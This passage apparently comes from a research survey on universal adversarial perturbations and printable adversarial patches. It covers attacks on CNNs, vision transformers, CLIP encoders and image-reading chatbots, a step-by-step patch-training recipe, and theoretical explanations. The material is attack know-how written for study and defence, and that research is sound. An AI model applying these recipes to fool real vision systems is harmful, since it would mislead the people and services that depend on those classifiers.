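On four of the five networks, an attacker with no training images can now do better than the 2016 algorithm did with 10,000. Real images still help when the attacker has the target's weights, but they can make the perturbation transfer less well to other networks. A pattern that Lee and colleagues computed on ResNet-152 fooled the five networks on 79% of images on average, against 74% for the 2023 method. Their fooling rate on ResNet-50 also rose with the limit, from 66% at a limit of 8 to 78% at 10 and 95% at 16.

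### Evolutionary search and constrained patterns

An attacker who cannot compute gradients can evolve a pattern. In *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026) keep a population of up to 50 candidate patterns. They score each one by how many images in a batch of 64 it makes GoogLeNet misclassify, minus a penalty if the pattern is too large. The better candidates become parents. Each value in a child pattern comes at random from one of two parents, and occasional mutations replace a few values. The batch changes every four generations so that the patterns do not specialise in the same 64 images.

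After 64 generations, the pattern cut GoogLeNet's accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6%. It also reduced the accuracy of two networks not used in the search. ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 30.9%, a larger drop than GoogLeNet's, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, fell from 81.1% to 58.2%. The pattern's mean squared error was just under 50 on a 0–255 scale, which corresponds to an L2 norm of about 2,700, somewhat above the 2016 limit of 2,000. Gradients remain much more effective when the attacker has access to them. Shafahi and colleagues had used them to reduce GoogLeNet's accuracy to 19.8%.

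Nishad and colleagues extend universal perturbations to data whose values must obey rules. In a loan application, for example, the debt-to-income ratio has to agree with the debt and the income, and a perturbation that breaks this relation is easy to spot. Their method searches for the smallest v that makes the classifier mislabel every training example of one class without breaking any rules, and it penalizes violations more heavily as the search proceeds. It beat the strongest earlier method by 3 to 48 percentage points, depending on the data set. The only such rule for ordinary photographs is the valid range of pixel values, so this work matters more for finance, network traffic and industrial sensors than for image classifiers.

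### Attacks on CLIP

Many current systems classify images with CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) or one of its variants. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a vector, called an embedding, and another that does the same for text. To classify an image, the system compares the image's embedding with those of the candidate labels and picks the closest label. The user can change the labels without retraining, so an attacker may not know which labels are in use.

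Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, avoid this difficulty by ignoring labels. They look for the v that minimises the average similarity between the embeddings of x + v and x. In the targeted version, they maximise the similarity between the embedding of x + v and the embedding of a text the attacker has written.

To make the pattern transfer, the attack uses up to 64 public CLIP encoders as surrogates. Using all of them at every step would be slow, so each step uses at most 16. The selection rule favours encoders that the pattern currently fools least, with a bonus for those rarely used so far. In a smaller test with 16 surrogates, this rule scored 69.2% and random selection 66.9%, so most of the benefit seems to come from the variety of surrogates rather than how they are chosen.

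Huang and colleagues tested one pattern, with an L∞ limit of 12/255, on nine encoders that were not among the surrogates. They measured the share of the original accuracy that the pattern removed, so a fall from 70% to 25.6% would count as 63.4%. The pattern removed 63.4% on ImageNet and 75.6% on average over eight data sets. The best earlier method averaged 51.6%, and a pattern from a single surrogate averaged 48.4%.

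The pattern also affected chatbots that use CLIP-style encoders to read images, although much less evenly. It cut BLIP2's captioning score on a standard set of photographs by 64% and LLaVA's by 30%, while MiniGPT-4 lost only 4% on one question-answering test. *LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to chatbots that receive several images at once. It computes a small set of patterns on one open model and trains them to draw the model's attention away from the unaltered images, so the attacker doesn't need to control every picture in the conversation.

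### Newer networks compared with those of 2016

Universal perturbations now fool the networks of 2016 more often than they did then, with fooling rates of 92% to 98% when the attacker has both the weights and real images. Results on newer networks vary much more. With full access to the weights of two networks from 2022, Lee and colleagues' data-free method fooled ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, on 86.6% of images, but DeiT3, a vision transformer, on only 9.5%. The perturbation computed on DeiT3 fooled five older convolutional networks more often, at an average rate of 43%.

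Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to their method, which they designed around the activations of convolutional layers. Their tests on DeiT3 did not include any method that uses real images. Other transformers are clearly vulnerable. A pattern computed on GoogLeNet lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by 23 percentage points, and seven of the nine encoders that Huang and colleagues attacked were vision transformers. DeiT3 may still be harder to fool than most, since the ConvNeXt-B pattern changed only 14% of its labels.

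The CLIP results are not directly comparable with the 2016 fooling rates, because they use a different measure and a limit of 12 instead of 10. A fairer comparison is with Shafahi and colleagues, who cut ResNet-152's accuracy from 76.8% to 16.4% at a limit of 10. That is a 79% loss by Huang and colleagues' measure, against 63% for the CLIP encoders on ImageNet. But Shafahi and colleagues had the weights of the network they attacked, while Huang and colleagues attacked nine encoders with one pattern computed without using those encoders' weights.

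## Why one perturbation is tied to its image and another is not

A universal perturbation works on most photographs, but a perturbation computed for one photograph fails on most others. This difference comes from how the network responds to the same change in different images, as a classifier with just two inputs can illustrate.

### A toy classifier

Suppose a classifier scores an image with two values, x₁ and x₂, by multiplying them, and labels it A if the score is positive and B otherwise. The images P = (1, 0.2) and Q = (−1, −0.2) both score 0.2, so the classifier labels both A. Adding (0, −0.3) turns P into (1, −0.1), which scores −0.1 and is labeled B. The same change turns Q into (−1, −0.5), which scores 0.5, so it is still labeled A and is farther from the boundary with B.

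No other small change flips both images. Suppose the attacker adds (a, b) to each, with a between −1 and 1. Then 1 + a is positive, so P becomes B only if 0.2 + b ≤ 0, or b ≤ −0.2. But −1 + a is negative, so Q becomes B only if b ≥ 0.2. No b meets both conditions, so a shared change has to move x₁ by at least 1, while either image alone needs a change of only 0.2.

Overwriting a value, as a patch does, doesn't help here either. If the attacker replaces x₂ with a nonzero constant c, P scores c and Q scores −c. These scores have opposite signs, so exactly one image flips.

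The gradient of the score is (x₂, x₁), which is (0.2, 1) at P and (−0.2, −1) at Q. These gradients cancel, so an attack that averages gradients over both images has no direction to follow. This is an extreme case of the conflict between images that Nishad and colleagues describe.

If we add a third input, x₃, that is zero in every clean image, and change the score to x₁·x₂ − 2·x₃, the classifier gives the same answers as before on clean images. Setting x₃ to 0.2 lowers every score by 0.4, so the scores of P and Q both fall to −0.2 and the classifier labels both images B. The gradient with respect to x₃ is −2 at every image. A fixed pattern needs a direction like this, to which the model responds in the same way on every image.

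The image (1, 0.5) still scores 0.1 after this pattern is added and stays A, so the fooling rate is below 100%. Images that were already B move further into B, so all the errors are B labels, much as universal perturbations push images toward dominant labels. An attacker who tampers with training can create such a direction, but one who attacks an unmodified network has to find a direction that already exists.

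### Correlated decision boundaries

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether a perturbation made for one image works on others. They scaled several kinds of vector to the same L2 norm and added each to ImageNet validation images. The universal perturbation fooled CaffeNet on 85% of the images, and a random vector fooled it on 10%. A perturbation computed with DeepFool or FGSM for one randomly picked image fooled it on far fewer images than the universal one did, as did the sum of the per-input perturbations for a whole sample of images.

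The poor result for random vectors follows from geometry. In d dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 1/√d of its length along any given direction. To cross a boundary, it therefore has to be about √d times as long as the shortest perturbation that crosses it, and √d is about 390 for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. For most ImageNet images, the required norm is about 20,000. If the boundaries near different images had unrelated orientations, even the best universal perturbation would need a norm of that size. The actual universal perturbation has a norm ten times smaller, so the orientations must be related.

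To measure this relation, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest perturbation r(x) for each of n validation images. The shortest way to a boundary meets it at a right angle, so r(x) divided by its length is a normal to the boundary near x. They made these unit vectors the columns of a matrix:

N = [ r(x₁)/‖r(x₁)‖ … r(xₙ)/‖r(xₙ)‖ ]

Here x₁ to xₙ are whole images. The singular value decomposition of N gives a set of perpendicular directions, and each singular value measures how much of the columns lies along its direction. For a linear classifier with two classes, all the normals lie on one line, so only one singular value is above zero. For random columns, the singular values fall slowly. CaffeNet's singular values fell quickly, so a few directions account for most of the normals.

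In one test, a random vector of norm 2,000 from the space spanned by the leading 100 directions fooled nearly 38% of images not used to build the matrix, almost four times the rate for an unrestricted random vector. The universal perturbation fools even more because the algorithm searches for a particularly effective direction instead of taking one at random.

However, correlated normals are not enough for a universal perturbation, because the singular values of N do not depend on the normals' signs. In the two-input toy classifier, the smallest perturbation that moves P out of A is (0, −0.2), and the smallest for Q is (0, 0.2). Both normals lie on one line, so N has only one nonzero singular value, yet no small shared perturbation changes the labels of both images.

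In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) showed that if the boundary is flat near each image and the normals are correlated enough to lie close to an m-dimensional space, then there is a vector v such that for most images x, either x + v or x − v gets a new label. The length of v grows as √m instead of √d. The guarantee has two weaknesses. The attacker may have to choose the sign for each image, and m is usually larger than the number of classes in a deep network, which makes the guaranteed length too large to explain perturbations as small as the real ones.

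### Curved boundaries

Curvature can remove the sign problem. Someone facing the wall of a round room with a radius of five metres, and standing one metre from it, can reach it most quickly by walking straight ahead. They can also reach it by turning 90 degrees to the left or right and walking three metres. If the wall were straight, walking sideways would never reach it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call a boundary positively curved when it bends around the image as this wall bends around the person. If the boundaries near most images bend this way along the same direction v, then both v and −v can push most images across.

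Their 2017 theorem makes this precise. Suppose that most directions in an m-dimensional space have a curvature of at least κ near most images, and that every image is at distance 1 from its boundary. Then there is a universal perturbation with a norm of roughly

1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ

so stronger curvature allows a smaller perturbation.

They tested the idea on LeNet, a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. At boundary points near 100 training images, they computed the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the boundary bends, and averaged these matrices. The most positively curved directions of the average defined a subspace. Random vectors from this subspace fooled nearly 85% of validation images, about as many as the 2016 algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the space of normals fooled fewer. The 2016 patterns also lay along strongly curved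 directions, although the algorithm that found them does not measure curvature. The curved subspaces of two different CIFAR-10 networks partly overlapped, which would help explain transfer.

However, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of this research, notes that an image's vulnerability depends on its distance from the boundary, and a curved boundary need not be closer than a flat one. In trained networks, the curved directions and the vulnerable ones tend to coincide, so curvature may be a sign of the shared directions without causing the vulnerability. A shared direction also need not involve curvature, as in the toy classifier, whose score changes linearly along x₃.

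Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, studied what these directions do in ordinary classification. For each class, they found the most curved directions of its boundary and plotted the class score as an image moved along them. In one CIFAR-10 network, adding a mild diamond-striped pattern made almost any picture a "frog", and a different pattern turned frogs into something else. The curves for different images had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in height. The score of a class c was therefore approximately a sum:

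F(x) ≈ G(s) + H(rest of x)

where s is the component of the image along the chosen direction. The toy classifier with three inputs has exactly this form, with G = −2·x₃ and H = x₁·x₂.

Unlike x₃, the directions in real networks carry information about clean images. When Jetley and colleagues kept only a fairly small number of the most curved directions in the images, several networks still classified them well. The flattest directions contributed little. They conclude that a defence can't suppress the vulnerable directions without losing accuracy. For example, they shrank ImageNet pictures from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarged them again, which removes fine detail. The fooling rate of existing DeepFool perturbations on AlexNet fell from 100% to 42%, but accuracy on clean images also fell, from 58% to 48%. Making the perturbations ten times larger raised the fooling rate to 88%.

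DeepFool and FGSM perturbations also had large components along the curved directions. A per-input perturbation may therefore use many of the same directions as a universal one, but combine them in amounts and signs that suit a single image. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) bases a black-box attack on a related finding, that small subspaces of useful perturbations carry over well between network architectures and data sets. An attacker can therefore search such a subspace for each new image instead of all pixel values.

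### How the image and the pattern affect the logits

The attacks also differ in what the network outputs for the perturbation alone. In the toy classifier, the per-input change (0, −0.3) alone scores 0 × (−0.3) = 0, so it has no effect without an image. The pattern x₃ = 0.2 alone scores −0.4, the same change it makes to any image's score.

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) applied this kind of test to VGG-19. They ran the image, the perturbation and their sum through the network separately and recorded all 1,000 logits each time. They then measured how closely the logits of the sum followed those of each part, using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear relation and 0 for none. To check the method, they added random pairs of photographs. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the network gave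 the sum the label of one of the two photographs, and in 96% of these the label came from the photograph whose logits correlated more strongly with those of the sum.

When a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" was added to a photograph, the logits of the sum followed those of the perturbation and had almost no correlation with those of the photograph. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the perturbation contains features of its own and that the image is like noise added to them. With an untargeted universal perturbation, the perturbation's logits again had the stronger correlation with those of the sum, but by a smaller margin. With a per-input perturbation computed with PGD, the photograph's logits had the stronger correlation and the perturbation's logits predicted those of the sum poorly, but the label changed anyway. Zhang and colleagues infer that a per-input perturbation forms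 features only in combination with its image.

The main paper gives detailed results for only one randomly chosen photograph, which is a narrow basis for such a general claim. But a second experiment supports the part about universal perturbations. If images are only background noise, almost any collection of photographs should be enough to compute a universal perturbation. Zhang and colleagues computed targeted perturbations for GoogLeNet from ImageNet and from three unrelated collections. For each of the four collections, the attack success rate on ImageNet, averaged over eight target classes, was between 58.9% and 60.0%. White images and random noise worked less well as backgrounds, so the choice of background still matters somewhat.

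### Shifted perturbations

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, used PGD to compute targeted per-input and universal perturbations for the same ResNet-18, with the same limit on perturbation size. The network classified ImageNet pictures into ten broad classes, such as birds, boats and fungi. The two kinds of perturbation differed only in whether the attacker optimised them for one image or many.

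In one test, shifting per-input perturbations horizontally or vertically by more than eight pixels while the photograph stayed in place reduced the attack success rate to 10%, the chance level for ten classes. Universal perturbations shifted the same way became less effective but still worked on a substantial share of images. The effectiveness of a per-input perturbation thus depends on its alignment with the details of its own photograph.

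Park and colleagues explain why universal perturbations should still work when shifted. A photograph moved a few pixels to the left is still a natural photograph, so a universal perturbation should work on it. If the network gives similar answers when the whole picture moves, moving the photograph left has the same effect as moving the perturbation right. A perturbation for a single photograph, by contrast, is optimised to work in only one position.

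Universal perturbations also get much of their effect from visible features of the target class. Park and colleagues cut 64 random squares, 80 pixels a side, out of each universal perturbation and tested them separately. The most successful squares looked most like the target, such as one resembling a bird's head. The per-input perturbations had no such recognisable parts.

### Training on mislabelled images

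One might expect the more recognisable perturbation to contain more information about its target class. Park and colleagues found the opposite with a method from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. This earlier paper argues that networks learn patterns in images that predict the label well but that people do not notice. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number. It is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is useful but non-robust if an attacker with a small budget can reverse that relation:

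E[ y·f(x) ] > 0, but E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] < 0

δ may differ from image to image, as in a per-input attack. The product x₁·x₂ is a useful non-robust feature in this sense on P and Q. A change of 0.3 reverses it on either image, but the change must be downwards for P and upwards for Q.

To test whether perturbations contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues gave each training image a random target class, added a per-input perturbation towards that class, and relabelled the image as that class. For example, a picture of a dog might get an invisible "cat" perturbation and the label "cat". The labels look random to a person, but a new network trained on these images classified ordinary, correctly labelled test images well. The perturbations must therefore have contained real information about the classes.

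Park and colleagues repeated this experiment, then replaced the per-input perturbations with universal ones. Networks trained on images with per-input perturbations reached 74.5% accuracy on ordinary test images, but those trained on images with universal perturbations reached only 23.2%. Guessing would give 10%. The researchers kept only images on which the universal perturbation had succeeded and reduced the per-input training set to the same size, so neither failed attacks nor training set size explains the gap.

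Some of the 23.2% might come from robust features instead of non-robust ones. *Robust Feature Leakage*, a comment on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, points out that a small perturbation can also strengthen robust features very slightly, and that a network may learn from thousands of these traces. Park and colleagues tested for this by giving every class the label of the next one, so that robust features indicated the wrong class. With universal perturbations under an L∞ limit, accuracy fell from 26.5% to 19.1%. Leakage therefore accounts for only part of the signal.

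They also varied how many images had to share a perturbation. The table gives the test accuracy of a new network trained on each kind of perturbation.

| Images sharing one perturbation | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Percentage points above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 64.5 |
| 2 | 57.1% | 47.1 |
| 4 | 61.3% | 51.3 |
| 8 | 57.4% | 47.4 |
| 16 | 34.3% | 24.3 |
| 32 | 21.8% | 11.8 |
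| 256 | 19.1% | 9.1 |

Most of the signal is gone by 16 images, but recognisable shapes become obvious only at about 64. The drop from one image to two must occur because the images restrict each other, as P and Q do when they require opposite changes to x₂. Splitting the perturbation budget between two images does not explain the drop, because when Park and colleagues halved the budget for single images, accuracy was 76.6%, slightly higher than with the full budget. Even when all the images sharing a perturbation were similar, coming from one narrow ImageNet class such as a single breed of dog, accuracy was only 27.1%.

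### Transfer between images and between networks

Reuse on other images and transfer to other networks are separate properties. Park and colleagues took perturbations that had succeeded on their ResNet-18 and tried them on a VGG16 and on a second ResNet-18 trained from a different random start. Per-input perturbations produced the target label more often than universal ones for every target class on both networks.

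This seems to contradict the 2016 results because the experiments measured success differently. In 2016, universal perturbations fooled other networks on about 40% to 74% of images, but any change of label counted. Park and colleagues counted only changes to the chosen label. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a "sea lion" perturbation made for VGG-16 changed the label of 37% of images on ResNet-152, but produced the label "sea lion" on only 0.01%. Even on the closely related VGG-19, it produced the target label on just 14%.

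The toy classifier suggests why a perturbation can transfer to other networks but not to other images. Two networks trained on the same data are both likely to learn x₁·x₂ because it predicts the label. Adding (0, −0.3) then changes the predicted label of P on both networks but leaves the label of Q unchanged. The response to x₃ doesn't help classify clean images, so the two networks may not share it.

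### Agreement and dispute

There is still no accepted explanation of adversarial examples. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists several, including high-dimensional geometry, local linearity and inputs unlike natural images. The explanations of universal perturbations have more in common. Those based on boundary normals, curvature, separable class scores and dominant features all describe a response that stays much the same from one image to the next, but they differ on what produces it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call curvature the governing factor, while Zhang and colleagues explain universal perturbations without it and compute them with ordinary gradients.

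A second dispute is about whether the shared directions help with classification. Jetley and colleagues say that the network depends on them, while Park and colleagues find that universal perturbations contain little that a new network can learn from. But the experiments measure different things. Jetley and colleagues kept many directions per class and tested a network that had already learned to use them. Park and colleagues tested how much a new network could learn from patterns that each combine a few cues for one target. Both findings could be right, because a network may rely heavily on a cue that predicts the class poorly by itself.

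Zhang and colleagues compare per-input perturbations to noise, while Ilyas and colleagues say the perturbations contain features. Both results would be expected if the features exist only in the combination of perturbation and image, because Zhang and colleagues looked at the perturbation without its image, whereas the networks in the training experiments always received the two together. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that non-robust features are not the only cause of adversarial examples, and cite some built without them.

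### Theory on why shared directions arise

Some proofs for small networks show how ordinary training can produce a weakness shared across inputs. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) identifies settings in which training produces a vulnerable two-layer network even though a robust one would fit the data equally well. In these settings, a single perturbation works on every training example. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves a similar result for data that form clusters, and there the perturbation also transfers between networks. *Feature Averaging* (2024) describes the robust network that training misses, in which each neuron handles one cluster. With k clusters, the network that gradient descent finds is about √k times less robust. None of these proofs covers deep image classifiers.

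Researchers in 2025 and 2026 looked for the cause in how networks store information. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles, which is called superposition. For example, if three features lie in a plane 120 degrees apart, activating one with strength 1 changes the reading of each of the others by −0.5. On normal images few features are active at once, so this interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many features slightly so that their side effects add up.

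Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small artificial networks, more superposition generally made attacks more effective, and training on attacked examples reduced superposition. For ResNet-18, they could test only whether such training reduces superposition, and only indirectly, because nobody can yet measure or control superposition in a real network. They do not include universal perturbations among the six phenomena they say superposition could explain.

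A result by Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, bears more directly on the difference between the two attacks. They analyse a linear network that first compresses its input with a matrix W and then computes the score of each class k as the product of a weight vector wₖ and the compressed input. Under an L2 limit, the change that most increases the score of class k relative to class j is

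δ ∝ Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

The image x does not appear in this formula. For a linear network with ten classes, an attacker therefore needs only 90 patterns, one for each ordered pair of classes, to make the best possible attack of this kind on any image. In a real network, the best perturbation depends on the image because of the non-linear layers, just as the right change in the toy classifier depends on the image because of the product x₁·x₂.

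In the artificial networks, PGD perturbations closely matched the formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with zero for random vectors. As the networks' arrangements of features became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98%. Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted structure in attacks on vision transformers. They had given most of these transformers a narrow layer before the output to force superposition. They present superposition as one sufficient cause of vulnerability and as a complement to the older explanations.

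## Universal patches that can be printed

A universal perturbation covers the whole picture, so the attacker has to alter each image after the camera has taken it. In 2017, Brown and colleagues avoided this by letting the attacker change only the pixels in a small region, but by any amount, instead of changing every pixel slightly. The result is a visible pattern that someone can print and put in front of a camera.

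If m is a mask that equals 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and p is the patch, the attacked picture is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The photograph x has no influence inside the region, so the network receives the same values there on every image. In a convolutional network, the early layers therefore respond to the inside of the patch in the same way whatever surrounds it. The later layers combine this response with the rest of the picture, and the attacker needs a patch whose effect survives that step on most images.

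### Training for many positions and angles

A printed patch will appear at different places, sizes and angles in different photographs. Brown and colleagues allowed for this with a variant of expectation over transformation, a method that other researchers had used to make 3D-printed objects, such as a turtle that classifiers took for a rifle. The attacker averages over random views instead of optimising for a single one, and looks for the p that solves

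max over p of E₍ₓ,ₜ,ₗ₎ [ log Pr( ŷ | A(p, x, l, t) ) ]

Here ŷ is the target label, t is a random scaling and rotation, and l is a random location. A(p, x, l, t) is the picture made by applying t to the patch p and pasting it into the photograph x at l.

The logarithm heavily penalises images on which the patch fails. Suppose one patch gives "toaster" a probability of 90% on one image and 0.1% on another, while a second patch gives it 30% on both. The first has the higher average probability, 45%, but its average log-probability is −3.5, compared with −1.2 for the second, so training favours the second. Unlike an untargeted universal perturbation, a targeted patch needs no cap on the loss, because a log-probability cannot rise above zero.

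Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, used this approach to make patches of 50 by 50 pixels that work on three networks at once. One round of their training goes as follows:

1. Take a photograph that does not show the target class, and draw a random position and a random rotation of up to 22.5 degrees.
2. Rotate the patch and paste it into the photograph.
3. Run the picture through each of the three networks and compute the loss for the target label, −log Pr(ŷ).
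4. Backpropagate each loss to the patch and add up the gradients.
5. Do the same for the other 19 training photographs, then move the patch values in the direction that lowers the total loss.

The patch's top-left pixel may land in the middle of one picture and near the edge of another. Gradients from both positions update the same patch value, so the patch cannot be tuned to just one position. Pintor and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds of these updates for each patch. They kept the patch's size fixed, whereas Brown and colleagues also varied it.

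### The toaster patch

Brown and colleagues chose "toaster" as their target and worked with five ImageNet networks: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They compared four things to paste into a picture:

- a patch trained on all five networks and tested on the same five
- a patch trained and tested on a single network
- a patch trained on four networks and tested on the fifth, as a black-box attack
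- a picture of a real toaster, as a control.

*Adversarial Patch* tested each patch size by pasting the patch at random places into 400 randomly chosen test images. All the trained patches made the network classify images as "toaster" far more often than a pasted picture of a toaster did, so the presence of a toaster in the image does not by itself explain their success.

*LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) reports that, with white-box access, Brown and colleagues' patch had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of cases. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, that is a square 71 pixels wide. Their version disguised as a tie-dyed peace sign needed about 35% of the image for a similar result.

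"Adversarial Patch" (Brown et al., 2017) reports a physical test of a patch printed on an ordinary colour printer. VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the patch on the table, it classified a new photograph as "toaster" with 99% confidence. This was a white-box attack, because VGG16 was one of the networks used to train the patch, and the demonstration does not establish a success rate for printed patches in general.

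The patch worked less well on Demitasse, a third-party phone app for recognising objects, and had some effect only when it filled a large part of the picture. Brown and colleagues suggest this may be partly because they had not optimised the colours for printing. The app also used an unknown model that had played no part in training the patch.

### The salience explanation

In image classification, a photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, so the network must learn to pick out the most salient item. In Brown and colleagues' view, the patch works because it is far more salient to the network than any real object. They expected an object detector, which finds and labels each object in a picture separately, to label a toaster patch as a toaster and still recognise everything else.

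Some evidence fits this account. Zhang and colleagues found that a targeted universal perturbation largely determines the logits of the perturbed image. Many of Karmon and colleagues' universal patches also look like miniature versions of the target, with fur, eyes or a recognisable overall shape.

The prediction about detectors has held up less well. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) made a patch that suppressed nearly all detections by YOLOv3, a widely used detector, including detections of objects far from the patch. A patch can therefore affect the whole picture even when the network labels objects separately. But Lee and Kolter optimised their patch to suppress detections, so a toaster patch might still behave as Brown and colleagues expected.

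Karmon and colleagues tested the explanation on a classifier, using 2,800 pictures with a patch in the bottom right corner. They used gradient steps, which could change any part of a picture, to undo the error by pushing the picture either towards its original label or away from the target. If the patch held the network's attention, most of the changes should have fallen on it. But when they corrected a picture of a sports car that the network had labelled "iPod", the changes strengthened the front of the car and barely altered the patch.

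They then searched each picture for the patch-sized square with the strongest changes. This square overlapped the patch in only 0.1% to 5.4% of pictures, depending on the measure and the type of patch. A square placed at random would overlap a patch in the corner about 3% of the time, so the changes were far less concentrated on the patch than the salience account suggests.

Gradients are an imperfect test, however, because they measure the effect of a small change. If a patch has already pushed the network's response to its limit, changing the patch slightly may have no effect, even though removing it would restore the correct label. These experiments show that the patch determines the label, but they are weaker evidence that it does so by attracting the network's attention.

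### Patches made for one image

An attacker who needs to fool a classifier on only one picture can use a much smaller patch. The one-pixel attack, which Brown and colleagues compare with their toaster patch, alters only about a hundredth as much of the picture. But the two attacks differ in more than whether they can be reused on other pictures. Karmon and colleagues report that the one-pixel attack's success falls from about 70% of images to between 20% and 30% when the attacker wants a particular label. They add that the attack depends on the picture being very small, and that the pixel is usually near the centre.

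Karmon and colleagues' experiments allow a closer comparison because they made both kinds of patch for the same network, Inception v3, and at the same size, 42 by 42 pixels, or about 2% of the picture. In some tests they let the patch take values outside the valid pixel range, which an image file or a printer could not reproduce.

| Patch | Target is the top label | Target has at least 90% confidence | Any wrong label |
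|---|---|---|---|
| One image and one position, unlimited values | 91% | 75–79% | 98% |
| Universal, unlimited values | 89% | 43% | 100% |
| Universal, valid pixel values | 74.1% | 28.3% | 78.9% |

Karmon and colleagues trained their universal patches at random positions on 100 images, and the table gives the results on 100 new images with the patch in the bottom right corner. These patches produced the target label almost as often as the patches made for a single image, though with much less confidence. Universality alone therefore doesn't explain why Brown and colleagues needed 10% of the picture. Unlike the patches of Karmon and colleagues, theirs also had to work at different angles and sizes and, in the main test, on five networks.

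Moving a patch made for one image by a single pixel brought back the original label with high confidence. Moving it to another image also failed, unless Karmon and colleagues moved a border of the original picture along with it. The patch evidently worked together with the pixels around it, much as a per-input perturbation does with its photograph. It can also be small for this reason, since the attacker can exploit whatever the picture already contains at that spot, while a universal patch can't rely on the content of any particular picture.

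Karmon and colleagues tested a universal patch whose pixel values were not limited to the valid range and found that, on average, it produced the target label with at least 90% confidence at 83% of positions in an image. A patch's success depends on both the target class and the image's original class. With valid pixel values, the "baseball" patch gave its target an average probability of 98% on images of bananas, while the "volcano" patch gave its target only 6%. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a small patch can imitate a baseball's local texture more easily than a volcano's overall shape. On images of academic gowns, the baseball patch reached only 18%, and none of the other 13 patches exceeded 2%.

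### Transfer to other networks

A patch that works on any image may still fail on another network. To measure this, Pintor and colleagues made ten patches, each for a different target class, such as "banana", "cup" or "electric guitar". They trained the patches on three fairly small networks, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet. They then applied each patch to 5,000 ImageNet pictures, covering 5% of each picture, and tested 127 networks on the results. The table shows some of their findings.

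| Network | Used in training the patches? | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Yes | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| SqueezeNet | Yes | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| GoogLeNet | No | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet | No | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| Inception v3 | No | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
| ResNet-50 trained to resist small perturbations (Salman and colleagues' version) | No | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% |

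On the 12 networks that Pintor and colleagues report in detail and that were not used to make the patches, the patches produced the target label on 0.3% to 10.6% of images. They still caused many other errors, lowering accuracy on Inception v3, for instance, by 28 percentage points. Targeted universal perturbations show the same pattern.

On GoogLeNet, however, the target was often close to the top, ranking among the five most probable labels in 33% of cases and first in 9%. A larger patch, or one trained on more varied networks, might have put the target first in the remaining cases, so the low rates are a fair measure of these ten patches but not an upper limit for patches in general.

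### Vision transformers and CLIP

A vision transformer relates distant parts of a picture from its first layers, so results on convolutional networks may not carry over. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, tested four transformers that they had adapted to decide whether a picture shows a person. During training, they varied the patch's size, angle and brightness, as is usual, and also added random folds like creases in clothing.

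The patches hid the person in 40% of pictures on the most resistant of the four models, 99.97% on the least resistant, and about 65% on the other two. Two of the models came from Google and had the same design, but the patches worked 40% of the time on the one with the larger pre-training collection and 66% of the time on the other. This suggests that more varied training data helps models resist the patches.

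These patches were 30% to 60% of the image size, so they may have hidden some people simply by covering them. Cools and colleagues list a separate training run for each transformer, so apparently the method transferred from convolutional networks to transformers and the patch did not, although they present the results as evidence that patches transfer. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) cites an earlier universal patch that reached up to 97.1% on ViT-B/16, but its own method uses a generator network to make a different patch for every image.

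Huang and colleagues give a stronger test of transfer between models. Besides faint universal perturbations, they made patches for CLIP encoders and tested them on encoders they had not used in training. They optimised both the mask and the pattern, with a penalty on the mask's total size. A patch trained on 16 surrogate encoders removed 49.9% of the original accuracy, averaged over eight data sets. Patches trained on 32 and 64 surrogates removed 55.9% and 96.0%, respectively.

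Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the number of surrogates. But they also weakened the size penalty each time, to a third of its original strength by the last patch, so the jump from 56% to 96% may come largely from a bigger patch. The result still shows that one visible pattern can disable many CLIP encoders whose weights the attacker has never seen, at least when the pattern's size has no fixed limit.

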